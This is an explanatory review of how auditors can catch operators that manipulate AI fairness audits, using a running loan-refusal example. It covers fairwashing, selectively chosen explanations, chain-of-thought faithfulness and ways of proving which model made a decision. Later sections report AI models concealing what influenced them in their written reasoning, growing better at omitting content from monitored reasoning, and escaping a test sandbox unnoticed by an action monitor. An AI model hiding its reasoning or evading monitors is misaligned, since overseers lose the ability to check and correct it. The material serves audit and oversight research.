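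Verma, Manisha and Gujar tested two ordinary models, logistic regression (a simple statistical model) and a small neural network. The gaps that an operator could introduce with either model after an audit stayed well below the bound. On a dataset of criminal defendants, auditing more than about 50 people left very little scope to change the logistic regression model.

How much an operator can manipulate an audit depends heavily on the type of model. Godinot and colleagues compared linear models, simple neural networks and two kinds of model built from decision trees, with 500 combinations of settings in all, and audited a tenth of each dataset. On the two larger datasets, the linear models left almost no room for manipulation. On two of the three datasets, some tree-based models left nearly the maximum. A lender that uses a simple scoring formula is therefore easier to hold to its audited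 behaviour, but only if the auditor can be sure that it will keep using one. Otherwise, the auditor has to assume that the lender could switch to any type of model.

Sending the old applications again is a weak safeguard, since the lender can store its earlier answers and repeat them. New applications would be better, but Lemma 1 applies if they go through the lender's audit interface. Cryptography can also bind a lender to the model it showed the auditor. Verma, Manisha and Gujar study a single audit and leave repeated audits and continuous monitoring to later work.

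### Knowledge that the operator does not have

In *Robust ML Auditing*, the auditor uses cases with known correct answers to get some idea of what honest answers would look like. For the lender, these might be past borrowers who are known to have repaid or defaulted. A lender that alters its answers to look fair will usually get more of these cases wrong, so the auditor treats an unusually high error rate as a sign of manipulation.

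Suppose the lender's real model is wrong in 12 percent of 2,000 such cases, and the auditor flags error rates above 15 percent. If the lender alters 100 answers and every change creates a new error, its error rate rises to 17 percent and the auditor flags it. But if 25 of the changes happen to correct mistakes and the other 75 create new ones, the rate rises only to 14.5 percent and the lender passes.

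The method works only if the lender doesn't know what the auditor knows. Theorem 3.2 in the same paper shows that a lender can always get past an auditor whose knowledge is public. Here, the auditor accepts a model as honest if it makes few enough errors on the known cases. Some of the accepted models must also be fair, because otherwise the auditor could conclude that every plausible lender was unfair without sending a query. A lender that knows which models the auditor accepts can answer with one of the fair ones and appear both honest and fair. An auditor therefore shouldn't test the lender on a well-known public dataset, however good the data are.

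Even an auditor with secret knowledge may fail to catch a lender that moves its answers towards equality. The chance of catching it depends on how large the gap between the groups is in the correct answers, compared with the error rate that the auditor tolerates. If the correct answers show no gap, the method cannot work, because the lender can make its answers more equal without moving them away from the correct ones.

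Garcia Bourrée and colleagues simulated audits of 100 to 5,000 queries, using US census records and photographs of celebrities. In an initial comparison of ways to manipulate the answers, platforms could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. When the researchers based the tolerated error rate on the best accuracy any of their models achieved, large enough audits stopped platforms from hiding any unfairness in one of the four tests, recognising whether a person in a photograph was smiling. In the other three, platforms could still hide some unfairness from a large audit.

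They attribute the difference to the task. Smiles are easy to recognise, so all competent models have similar error rates and an altered one stands out. Predicting who will repay a loan is much harder, and honest lenders may differ widely. An auditor of the lender should probably expect results more like those of the other three tests, and use private cases to find suspicious answers, not to clear the lender.

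### A second source that need not be perfect

Lemma 1 no longer applies once the auditor has evidence of the lender's real decisions. With a perfect copy of those decisions, a single disagreement with the audit interface would prove that something was wrong, but auditors rarely have such a copy. The main contribution of *Leveraging Imperfect Sources* is a test that still works when the two sources are hard to match.

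One of its examples is a hiring platform whose audit interface has a field for each candidate's gender, while its public form takes only a CV. To compare the two, the auditor has to guess gender from first names. A crude rule based on the last letter gets 94.2 percent of the matches right for French names. The other 5.8 percent produce mismatches even if the platform is honest, so the auditor has to check whether there are more mismatches than these errors would explain.

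Suppose the lender's auditor collects decision letters from 127 people in group B and compares them with the audit interface's answers. With the same matching accuracy, the auditor would find about 7 mismatches (127 × 0.058) if the lender were honest.

A lender that wants to reduce its measured gap from 20 points to 10 has to turn 100 of group B's 600 refusals into approvals, which alters 10 percent of the group's answers. If p is the matching accuracy and γ is the share of answers altered, the chance of a mismatch is

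γp + (1 − γ)(1 − p)

The first term covers altered answers that the auditor matches correctly, and the second covers genuine answers that the auditor matches wrongly. With γ = 0.1 and p = 0.942, the chance of a mismatch is about 14.6 percent, or about 19 mismatches in 127 checks.

The auditor now needs a cutoff. If 13 or more mismatches count as evidence of manipulation, the auditor would falsely accuse an honest lender about 3 percent of the time and catch the dishonest one about 94 percent of the time.

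The auditor's chance of catching the lender depends on which people it checks. If the 127 people came equally from both groups, only about 5 percent of their answers would be altered, because the lender altered none of group A's answers. The expected number of mismatches would fall to 13, and the auditor would catch the lender only a little more than half the time.

The paper's own simulation gave a lower result than the 94 percent in this example. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Women received the favourable prediction at 24 percent of the rate for men, far below the 80 percent they required. The simulated platform then reversed some of the unfavourable answers about women on its audit interface. When it reversed 32 percent of them, the test detected the manipulation 70 percent of the time. This was with 127 checks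 out of 750 queries, matching accuracy of 94.2 percent and a 5 percent limit on false accusations.

If 32 percent of all the checked answers had been altered, the formula would predict almost certain detection. One possible reason for the lower figure is that the checks included men, whose answers the platform had not altered. Whatever the reason, an auditor who uses the formula to plan an audit should treat it as optimistic and allow for more checks. Each check also uses some of the auditor's limited queries, leaving fewer for measuring the gap.

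The auditor must estimate the matching accuracy without the operator's help. Lemma 2 in the paper shows that the test becomes useless if the operator can supply the figure. In the example, the lender could claim that the matching was only 85.4 percent accurate. The auditor would then expect 19 mismatches from an honest lender, and the 19 caused by the manipulation would look normal. The paper recommends basing the estimate on censuses, demographic surveys or journalists' investigations, and compares the rule that the operator must not supply it to the independence required of financial auditors.

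The method tests fairness and honesty separately, because a lender could fail the fairness test with truthful answers or pass it with altered ones. The paper argues that these cases call for different legal responses. That seems right, since a regulator can at least correct an unfair model that the lender reports truthfully.

When an auditor can get a second source, it also seems more useful than private knowledge of the correct answers. The auditor can use it to check whether the lender gave them the same decisions it gave its customers, so the model's ordinary errors don't affect the result. If the auditor can't get customers' decisions, private knowledge may be all they have.

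### Unannounced and disguised queries

The most obvious second source is the service that customers use. An auditor could apply for loans through the lender's website and compare the outcomes with those from the audit interface. This works only if the lender doesn't recognise the auditor's applications and treat them differently.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues write that current practice requires auditors to notify platforms before an audit. Their analysis assumes the worst case, in which the platform receives every query at once and knows that all of them come from the auditor. An unannounced audit would give the lender less time to prepare a substitute model. Surprise would achieve little on a dedicated audit interface, however, because the lender can connect a second model to it before any audit is planned.

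*Leveraging Imperfect Sources* therefore recommends that the law give auditors access to public-facing services as well as to audit interfaces. It also suggests that auditors change their network addresses and imitate ordinary users. These precautions make it harder, but not impossible, for a platform to identify auditors.

The content of a query can also reveal that it comes from an auditor. Volkswagen's software detected tests by their published driving pattern, regardless of who was running them. A thousand loan applications that are identical except for the postcode would be just as easy to detect. The auditor could spread them over several months and vary the other details, though this would make the comparison less precise. For searches, the Ad Library case suggests drawing the keywords at random from a long list and changing them each time.

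Auditors can pose as ordinary users more easily on social media than as loan applicants. Anyone can open an account and scroll through a feed, but a loan applicant may need identity documents and a credit history, which an auditor can't simply invent. Auditors can instead use decision letters sent to real applicants, which record decisions the lender made before it knew an auditor would see them. The auditor can then send the same applicants' details to the audit interface and check whether the decisions match.

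The lender might recognise a past applicant's details and return the true outcome, but alter its answers about invented people. To guard against this, the auditor can also measure the gap on real past applications and keep secret which of them came with a letter. The lender must then either return the true answers, which reveal the gap, or alter some without knowing which ones the auditor can check.

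## What explanations and written reasoning can and cannot prove

The decision letters an auditor collects usually give a reason as well as an outcome. The letter refusing application A-7731, for example, might cite low income. The auditor can compare the outcome with the answer from the audit interface, but the reason is harder to check because the lender's software produced it and several reasons could fit the same refusal.

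### Three explanations of one refusal

Suppose the lender's model uses only income and debts. The applicant behind A-7731 earns 31,000, owes 12,000 and scored 0.41, below the cutoff of 0.50.

A feature attribution splits a score among the inputs that produced it. The calculation needs someone to compare the applicant with, such as a reference applicant who earns 35,000 and owes 8,000. The model gives these scores to the four possible combinations:

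| | Debts of 8,000 | Debts of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Income of 35,000 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Income of 31,000 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The attribution has to account for the drop from 0.60 to 0.41. If we lower the income first, the score falls by 0.10. If we raise the debts first and then lower the income, the second step costs 0.14. An input's Shapley value is its average effect over every order in which we could change the inputs:

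income: ½(0.50 − 0.60) + ½(0.41 − 0.55) = −0.12

debts: ½(0.55 − 0.60) + ½(0.41 − 0.50) = −0.07

The two values add up to −0.19, the whole difference between the two applicants. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026), a study of credit scoring, calls this property local accuracy and notes that Shapley values are the only attributions that combine it with two other desirable properties. With 20 inputs there are about 2.4 quintillion orders, so software usually takes shortcuts. SHAP, a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values, typically compares the applicant with many reference applicants and averages the results.

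A counterfactual describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "approved if income were 3,000 higher". Here the model gives 0.51 to someone who earns 34,000 and owes 12,000, so the statement is true.

Written reasoning is text from a language model, such as "The applicant's debts are high for this income, so the loan is risky." If the language model made the decision, the text is supposed to be the reasoning that led to it. If a separate scoring model made the decision, the text only puts that model's attributions into words.

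| Explanation | What the applicant can check | What an auditor who can query the model can check |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Whether the lender had the right income and debts | Whether the figures follow from the model, given the method and the reference applicants |
| Counterfactual | Whether a later application with a higher income succeeds, if the model is still the same | Whether the model approves that application today |
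| Written reasoning | Whether the facts in it are true | Whether the decision changes with the factors it cites, and with any that it leaves out |

### The lender can choose among accurate explanations

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) starts from the different interests people have in an explanation. Engineers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation, but a bank that has refused someone a loan would prefer one that the applicant can't contest. The bank usually produces the explanation, even where the law entitles the applicant to one.

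One argument is that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. The model contains many mathematical relations between inputs and outputs, and each explanation method summarises different ones. The facts about the model don't determine which method, settings and reference applicants to use. A lender that makes these choices can therefore pick an explanation that suits it without lying about the model's output.

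Changing only the reference applicant can reverse the explanation of A-7731. If the reference applicant has the same income of 31,000 but owes 8,000, income contributes nothing and debts contribute −0.09. If the reference applicant has the same debts of 12,000 but earns 35,000, debts contribute nothing and income contributes −0.14. The lender could therefore blame either factor alone using correct arithmetic.

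Bordt and colleagues found the same freedom in real data. They applied four explanation methods to one model's prediction about one person, which was based on 12 inputs from US census records. SHAP gave a large weight to the first input, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most weight to the ninth. The researchers also found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in German Credit, a public dataset of bank customers.

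The lender also chooses the model, and that choice can change the explanation without changing the decision. In one test, two types of model made the same prediction 94 percent of the time, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a person on whom they agreed. In another, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one credit model also worked for a second model that had made the same decision about the person.

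Many of these demonstrations concern a few people in small public datasets. They show that operators have room to choose, but not how often operators exploit it. Pratama and Tseng give a rough idea of how much methods disagree on a larger dataset of 32,581 credit applications. SHAP and another common method, LIME, shared eight of their ten most important inputs, while two random lists of ten from the model's 17 inputs would share about six. The two methods agreed only weakly on the order, so the main reason in a refusal letter could easily depend on which one the lender used.

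### A true reason can be poor advice

A lender can also give one true reason and leave out another. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) describes a family that applies for US public housing with assets above the $100,000 limit and a home suitable to live in, either of which disqualifies it. Given the rules and the application, a language model correctly explained that the assets were too high but did not mention the home. If the family brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would be refused again because of the home.

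Arunkumar tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules covering software access and US benefits, and scored 141,750 explanations. In six of the seven sets, when a refusal had several independent causes, fixing any single one almost never led to approval. Of the 17,859 explanations that fully stated at least one true reason, 37 percent cited only facts that the person could not change in any way that would lead to approval. The strongest commercial models did much better, giving usable reasons for 92 to 99 percent of refusals with several causes. Most of the reasoning models tested still fell below 80 percent when a refusal had four or more causes.

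Standard tests of faithfulness, the extent to which an explanation reflects what the model did, also disagree about an explanation like the family's. The explanation passes a test that keeps only the cited fact and checks whether the refusal remains, because the assets alone bar the family. It fails another that removes the cited fact and checks whether the refusal disappears, because the home still bars them. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three published tests, including versions of these two, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

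An operator could therefore report whichever test its explanations pass. Shanklin and colleagues want auditors to justify the test by the purpose of the explanation. Most refused applicants want to know what would get them approved, so Arunkumar's question, whether acting on the explanation can change the decision, seems right for them.

### One explanation cannot expose a hidden reason

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares the operator to a bouncer who turns people away from a club because of their skin colour but says it is because of their shoes. The paper examines whether a customer who sees only decisions and explanations can discover the real reason.

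A customer who has only one decision and one explanation can't tell whether the lender used the forbidden input, because an honest lender that never looks at that input could have refused the same person and given the same explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan's proof of this holds even though they assume that every explanation fits both the applicant's details and the decision.

Auditors can learn more by comparing several decisions. Suppose a man and a woman both earn 31,000 and owe 12,000, and the lender approves him and refuses her. If the lender may use only income and debts, it must have used a forbidden input. Le Merrer and Trédan call this an incoherent pair, and they prove that a model can produce one if and only if it uses a forbidden input.

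The proof assumes a fixed model that always gives the same answer to the same application. It also depends on which inputs count as forbidden. If the lender may use postcodes, it could use them as a stand-in for group membership without creating any incoherent pairs.

Finding a pair takes many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on the German Credit dataset and treated four inputs as forbidden: employment, age, foreign status, and sex with marital status. They gave each of 50 applicants the other applicants' values for these inputs. Swapping all four changed 4.25 percent of the predictions, and swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27 percent.

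At those rates, a tester would need about 107 pairs for all four inputs and about 1,700 for sex and marital status to be 99 percent confident of finding an inconsistency. The researchers give 160 and 2,555, but those counts correspond to 99.9 percent confidence. They had not built these networks to discriminate, so a lender that relied heavily on a forbidden input would be easier to catch.

Even 107 pairs are far too many for one applicant to submit, and the lender could block someone who kept applying. An auditor with black-box access could send thousands in a day, provided the interface doesn't substitute different answers. A campaign group could instead collect letters from many applicants, but few of them would match on every permitted input. If the search finds no inconsistent pairs, there may still be some among the applications that nobody tried.

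### How auditors can make explanations useful

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the operator's explanations and test the decisions directly. They are right about measuring a gap between groups, but their conclusion seems too strong for individual letters. A counterfactual in a letter is a prediction about the model, so an auditor can disprove a false one with a single query. If a tenth of the lender's counterfactuals were false, an auditor who tested 30 at random would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. Passing the test would show that the tested statements are true, although the lender could still have chosen the least embarrassing of many true statements.

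An auditor with access to the model can also compute the explanations independently, so the lender no longer chooses the method and reference applicants. Bordt and colleagues object that even then, no explanation is uniquely correct. The auditor can respond by reporting a range. Across the three reference applicants used above, income contributes between 0 and −0.14 and debts between 0 and −0.09. The auditor could fairly report that both inputs can lower the score, but not that income was "the" reason for the refusal.

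A third option is to use a model simple enough to read in full. Suppose the lender used a scorecard that adds points for income, subtracts points for debts and subtracts five more for certain postcodes. Anyone who saw the scorecard could find the postcode rule without an explanation. Bordt and colleagues expect most of their criticisms not to apply to such models, but they knew of no research that had tested this with a deceptive operator.

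Lenders may object that simple models predict defaults less well. Pratama and Tseng report that complex models outperform logistic regression by enough that institutions are unwilling to give up the advantage. But extra complexity can bring little improvement. Their combination of five models missed only six fewer of the 1,422 defaults than a standard random forest did. This doesn't show that a scorecard would do as well, because a random forest combines many decision trees and is also too complicated to read. It does suggest that auditors should ask lenders to measure how much each increase in complexity improves predictions.

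### Letters that a language model writes from attributions

Pratama and Tseng also tested the common practice of having a language model write reasons from attributions. They gave the top four factors to a small model (2.7 billion parameters). In one case they audited, it described three of the four as raising the applicant's risk when the attributions showed that they lowered it. The prose was fluent, so a loan officer would have had little reason to doubt it.

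That is one failure by a very small model. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) prints a refusal letter that the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for a German Credit applicant. The letter gave the length of the loan as the reason, and its figures, directions and ranking all matched the attributions. It also suggested a loan closer to 18 months. Attributions alone can't confirm that the credit model would approve an 18-month loan, so someone would have to query it to find out.

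A program can easily detect errors like the reversed factors by comparing each statement in the letter with the attributions behind it. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking the text after the model writes it instead of relying on careful instructions beforehand. The check catches statements that misreport the attributions, but a letter that passes still has all the weaknesses of those attributions.

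### Whether a model's reasoning reflects what drove its answer

When a language model makes the decision itself, an auditor may have no separate attributions to compare with its text. Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The auditor might hope that these steps record how the model decided.

Researchers test this by changing something and observing the answer and the text. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several early tests in which experimenters asked for an answer without reasoning, put a mistake into the reasoning, or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the written reasoning.

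In a later design, experimenters slip a hint suggesting an answer into the question, look for cases in which the model switches to that answer, and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models mentioned the hints they used in only 1 to 20 percent of cases. Young's 2026 evaluation of 12 models with published weights found that between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the reasoning was faithful, and that training methods predicted faithfulness better than model size did. The two studies tested different sets of models, so the higher figures don't prove that models improved. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* also cites evidence that training which rewards only correct answers lowers faithfulness by 10 to 14 percentage points without affecting accuracy.

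*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) tested seven language models as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. For each factor, such as the applicant's gender or religion, another language model wrote two versions of an application that were meant to differ only in that factor. The researchers counted how often the decision flipped in each direction. They reported a hidden influence if the difference between the two counts was statistically significant and the loan officer model's reasoning cited the factor in no more than 30 percent of the flipped cases.

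All seven models showed such influences, which changed approval rates by 1.5 to 6 percentage points. Some models favoured women, applicants from ethnic minorities, or people who wrote in a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in 12.4 percent of the flipped cases. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. An auditor who read either explanation alone would have seen what looked like ordinary financial judgment.

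The method seems fairly reliable. When the researchers instructed a model to apply a bias and keep it out of its reasoning, they detected the bias 85 percent of the time. When the model applied a bias openly, they always correctly classified it as stated. But the method can find only factors that a person or program has selected for testing. The edited applications may also differ in more than the intended factor, and the seven models tested are no longer the newest.

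An auditor can run this test with black-box access and without trusting anything the model writes. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models consistent with their own statements, describes a second test, which starts from the written reasoning. If the reasoning lists debts as the decisive factor, the auditor changes the debts and checks whether the decision changes as the reasoning implies. This test finds stated reasons that had no effect, whereas the first finds influences that the reasoning left out.

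Auditors with white-box access may be able to check a single piece of reasoning against the model's computation. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trained a classifier on a model's internal signals to detect where the model's text departs from its computation. This could help an auditor who has one disputed decision and cannot test thousands of variations.

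### Newer models need to write less

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading models' reasoning was a promising but imperfect, and perhaps fragile, way to catch intended misbehaviour. The evidence from 2026 supports the worry about fragility.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the most capable models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that let people monitor models are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

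AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a previous best of about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks and roughly estimated 15 to 40 minutes. Many loan applications take a person less time than that to judge. Although lending differs from mathematics, a model this capable may be able to decide a loan application without writing anything down first.

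AISI also instructed models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models omit content in ordinary use, without such instructions.

OpenAI reports the same trend in its *Safety overview* (2026), which says that GPT-6 Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor did and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack quotes OpenAI as finding that Astra more often wrote "empty or nearly empty" reasoning. OpenAI based its findings largely on tests in which it pushed the model to evade monitoring, and it found Astra better behaved overall than the earlier model. OpenAI still concluded that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

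Reading a model's actions is not a complete substitute. In another AISI experiment, models tried to break out of a restricted test environment while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest environment, 45 percent of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The Mythos model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45 percent figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which it refused to try.

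These experiments concern dangerous behaviour by AI agents, but the results about omitted content also matter for decisions about people. An operator could instruct its model to leave a factor out of its written reasoning, and newer models are better at complying. The auditor should therefore ask for the full instructions the model received as well as the text it wrote. Paired applications would reveal the factor's influence even if the operator hid the instructions.

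### Reasoning that the operator does not show

The operator may also show the auditor only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it. Disclosing the full reasoning would fix this, but it would not fix unfaithful reasoning, which leaves out or misstates what influenced the decision. For example, if an applicant's postcode influenced a language model's decision to refuse a loan, the full reasoning would reveal this only if the model had written it down.

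| What the full reasoning contains | The auditor gets the full text | The auditor gets a summary or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| It cites the postcode | The auditor can read the reason | The summary may leave it out |
| It doesn't cite the postcode | Only further tests can reveal the influence | Only further tests can reveal the influence |

Both problems are easiest to study in models with published weights, because researchers can run these models themselves and read everything the models write. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the thinking text of such models with their visible answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study by Xiong and colleagues that found that internal reasoning may be more faithful than visible output. If that holds generally, an operator that releases only the final answer withholds the better evidence of how the model reached it.

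Operators can have honest reasons for releasing only a summary. The full text may contain trade secrets or other people's personal data, although letting auditors read it in a supervised room would largely address that concern. If the lender's vendor returns only a summary, the lender may not have the full text, and the auditor has to ask the vendor for it.

The party that runs the language model could log a hash of the full reasoning as soon as the model writes it, so that an auditor can later check that nobody has shortened or rewritten the text. To find out whether the applicant's postcode affected the decision, the auditor would still have to change the postcode and run the application through the system again.

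## Proving which model made a decision

An auditor who changes the postcode on an application and runs it again learns how one model behaves, but the lender may have used a different model to refuse application A-7731. In the fairwashing example, the auditor saw a model that approves 60 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other, while customers got one that approves 60 and 40 percent. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for an insurer that has passed an audit. Its customers need to know that it still uses the certified model, which the insurer wants to keep private.

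Queries alone can't settle this, but three mechanisms can tie a decision to a particular model.

| Mechanism | What goes in | What comes out | Whom the auditor must trust | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running a sample | The committed model and a sample of past decisions | A count of decisions that differ | Whoever supplies the sample and the inputs | The auditor needs to use the model |
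| Hardware attestation | The model and its software, loaded on a protected chip | A signed statement of what the chip loaded | The chip's maker and whoever has the machine | Physical access |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The commitment, the application, the outcome and the secret weights | A file that anyone can check | Nobody at the lender, only the cryptography and the proof software | Computing cost |

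### Committing to one model

The lender first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that binds it to one model without revealing the model. Luck and colleagues write this as

com = Commit(m; ρ)

where m is the model and ρ is a random number that the lender keeps secret. In practice the commitment can be a hash of the two together. The random number matters most for small models. If the lender used a scorecard with only a few whole-number weights, a competitor could otherwise hash every plausible scorecard until one matched.

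The commitment should cover everything that turns an application into an outcome, not just the weights. Without changing the weights, the lender could apply a cutoff of 0.50 to group A and 0.55 to group B, or change how its software fills in missing incomes. As with the hash chains that protect logs, someone outside the lender also has to hold a dated copy of the commitment.

### Re-running a sample of decisions

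An auditor who may use the model can check the commitment against real decisions:

1. The lender gives the auditor the model and the random number in a secure room. The auditor recomputes the commitment and compares it with the published one.
2. The auditor draws a random sample of March's 2,000 decisions from a list that the lender did not write, such as the mailing firm's.
3. For each decision, the auditor obtains the inputs that reached the model and the outcome in the applicant's letter.
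4. The auditor runs the committed model on those inputs and counts the outcomes that differ.

If the lender really used the model that approves 60 and 40 percent, at least 100 of the 2,000 outcomes will differ from those of the committed model. A sample of 60 then has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one that differs. If the lender changed only 10 decisions, the auditor would need to check about 520 decisions for the same chance.

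The auditor also needs the record of human interventions, because a difference may mean that a loan officer overruled the model, not that the operator substituted another one. Even when the answers match, a different model could have produced the decision. This hardly matters for fairness if the sample is random, because a model that agrees with the committed one on nearly every applicant produces nearly the same gap.

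Re-running 60 applications through a small scoring model takes almost no computing power. Large language models are harder to re-run, partly because they need expensive hardware and partly because the same model can give different answers to the same input.

### Why identical models can disagree

Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then rounds 100.8 to 101.

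*Vosti* (2026) explains that the order in which graphics processors (GPUs) perform such additions depends on the size and shape of the work, which can depend on how many other customers' requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same model received one prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though the program always picked the most likely next token.

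For a scoring model the effect is small. One machine might compute 0.499999 and another 0.500001, which fall on opposite sides of a 0.5 cutoff. The auditor and the lender can agree on a tolerance in advance, such as 0.0001, and treat applicants that close to the cutoff as undecidable. The tolerance has to be tight. If it were 0.05, the lender could lower every group B score by 0.04 without exceeding it.

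In a language model, one changed token can alter all the text after it, so some engineers try to remove all variation between runs. *Vosti* calls a system deterministic if the same model, settings, prompt and sampling state always produce bit-for-bit identical numbers, and its software uses an automated prover to check parts of the computation for this property. *EigenAI* (2026) explains that exactness lets two parties settle a dispute by checking whether their outputs are equal, whereas even a one-bit difference makes honest disagreement look like cheating. *LLM-42* (2026) instead checks tokens by replaying them in a fixed order.

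These approaches work best when everyone uses the same hardware and software, but a vendor may run several kinds of GPU. Karvonen and colleagues instead measure how much an output differs from what a trusted copy of the model would have produced. The vendor and the auditor use the same random seed, the number that determines how the program chooses among likely tokens. The auditor runs the prompt and the vendor's answer through the trusted copy, finds the token it would have chosen at each position, and scores how far the vendor's token falls short of that choice. The average score shows whether the differences are larger than rounding would explain.

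When the vendor was honest, more than 98 percent of the tokens matched. With 300 tokens of output, the method almost perfectly detected a vendor that had compressed the model's weights to four bits each. Subtler changes took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect. When the honest comparison group included different types of GPU, the standard score could not reliably detect the smallest changes to one of the three models, such as slightly more random sampling.

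The vendor does no extra work, but the auditor needs the weights and suitable hardware. If the lender's language model answers only "approve" or "refuse", each decision supplies a token or two, so the auditor would have to pool hundreds of decisions. The lender also shouldn't choose the seed, because it could try several until the model refused an applicant the lender didn't want.

Karvonen and colleagues also tested fingerprints of the model's internal computations, which revealed four-bit compression after two tokens. The fingerprints require the vendor to record extra data, and they prove less, because a match shows that the right model could process the text, not that it wrote the text.

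### Testing a vendor's model from outside

Often the auditor can't get the weights, and neither can the lender if it sends applications to a language model through a vendor's commercial interface. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could save money by secretly serving a different model from the one it advertises. From outside, poor service can look the same as this kind of substitution. Karvonen and colleagues report that when some companies served the model Kimi K2, its tool calls were only 61 to 72 percent similar to those of a reference version. They also mention a bug that degraded Anthropic's own service for weeks before anyone noticed.

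Statistical tests compare the interface's answers with those of a reference model. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues describe, the auditor collects answers to the same prompts from both and checks whether the two sets could have come from the same distribution. In another, the auditor takes one answer from the interface and typically 100 from the reference model, and ranks them all by the probability the reference model assigns to each. If the two models are the same, the interface's answer should be equally likely to have any rank.

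A vendor that knows about a simple score can defeat it. Karvonen and colleagues scored outputs by how unlikely each token was, on average, under the reference model. When they adjusted the randomness of a compressed model until its average matched the genuine model's, detection with this score fell almost to chance. Their own method, which relies on the shared seed, still detected the compressed model.

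Mixing models also makes detection harder. If a vendor sends one request in ten to a cheaper model, the average difference shrinks tenfold, and a test based on averages needs roughly 100 times as many samples. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) studies this problem for companies that resell access to other companies' models. Its benchmark covers 16 models from 10 families, and it evaluates detecting complete substitution separately from estimating the share of requests sent to another model. It counts an alarm as false only when the reseller serves the right model with the reference settings, so an alarm could also mean that the right model is running with different settings.

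These tests are useful for screening vendors because an auditor can run them without anyone's cooperation. They can't show which model handled application A-7731, and a vendor that recognised the test prompts could answer them with the genuine model.

### Attestation by protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected environment that the machine's other software cannot read or change. When the environment starts, the hardware hashes the program and signs the result with a key that software cannot extract. An auditor who knows the hash of the approved program can check this signed statement, called an attestation, with the manufacturer's public key and see whether that program is running.

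Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this both to test a model and to link later answers to the test:

1. The auditor and the model's provider each check the environment's attestation. The auditor then sends it encrypted test code and data, and the provider sends it the encrypted model. Neither sees the other's material.
2. The environment runs the test. It publishes the result in a public log, with a signed statement that includes the hashes of the model, the code and the data.
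3. When a user later sends a prompt, another protected environment loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the audited one.
4. The user receives the answer with an attestation that ties together the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

The lender could attach such a statement to each refusal letter. Schnabl and colleagues suggest a similar use after an accident, when the operator of a self-driving car might have to prove in court that the audited model was driving.

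The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed language model with 8 billion parameters (weights) on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without protection and $0.12 on a GPU. The protected version was therefore almost 50 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper gives a factor of 21.7, but its own prices show that this is the ratio between the unprotected processor and the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a version that runs on protected GPUs to have an overhead as small as fivefold. A loan-scoring model needs no GPU, so protection would roughly double the lender's computing bill, which is very small to begin with.

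Apple publishes fingerprints of the software behind Private Cloud Compute, its service for processing AI requests from Apple devices on its servers. Schnabl and colleagues compare their design with it because outsiders can rebuild and inspect the software environment in both. But Apple designs the hardware and runs the service, so users have to trust one company for both.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) extends attestable audits from test questions to decisions about grant proposals. Because applicants write the inputs, the system also has to guard against proposals that contain hidden instructions to the model. A lender whose language model reads applicants' statements would have the same problem.

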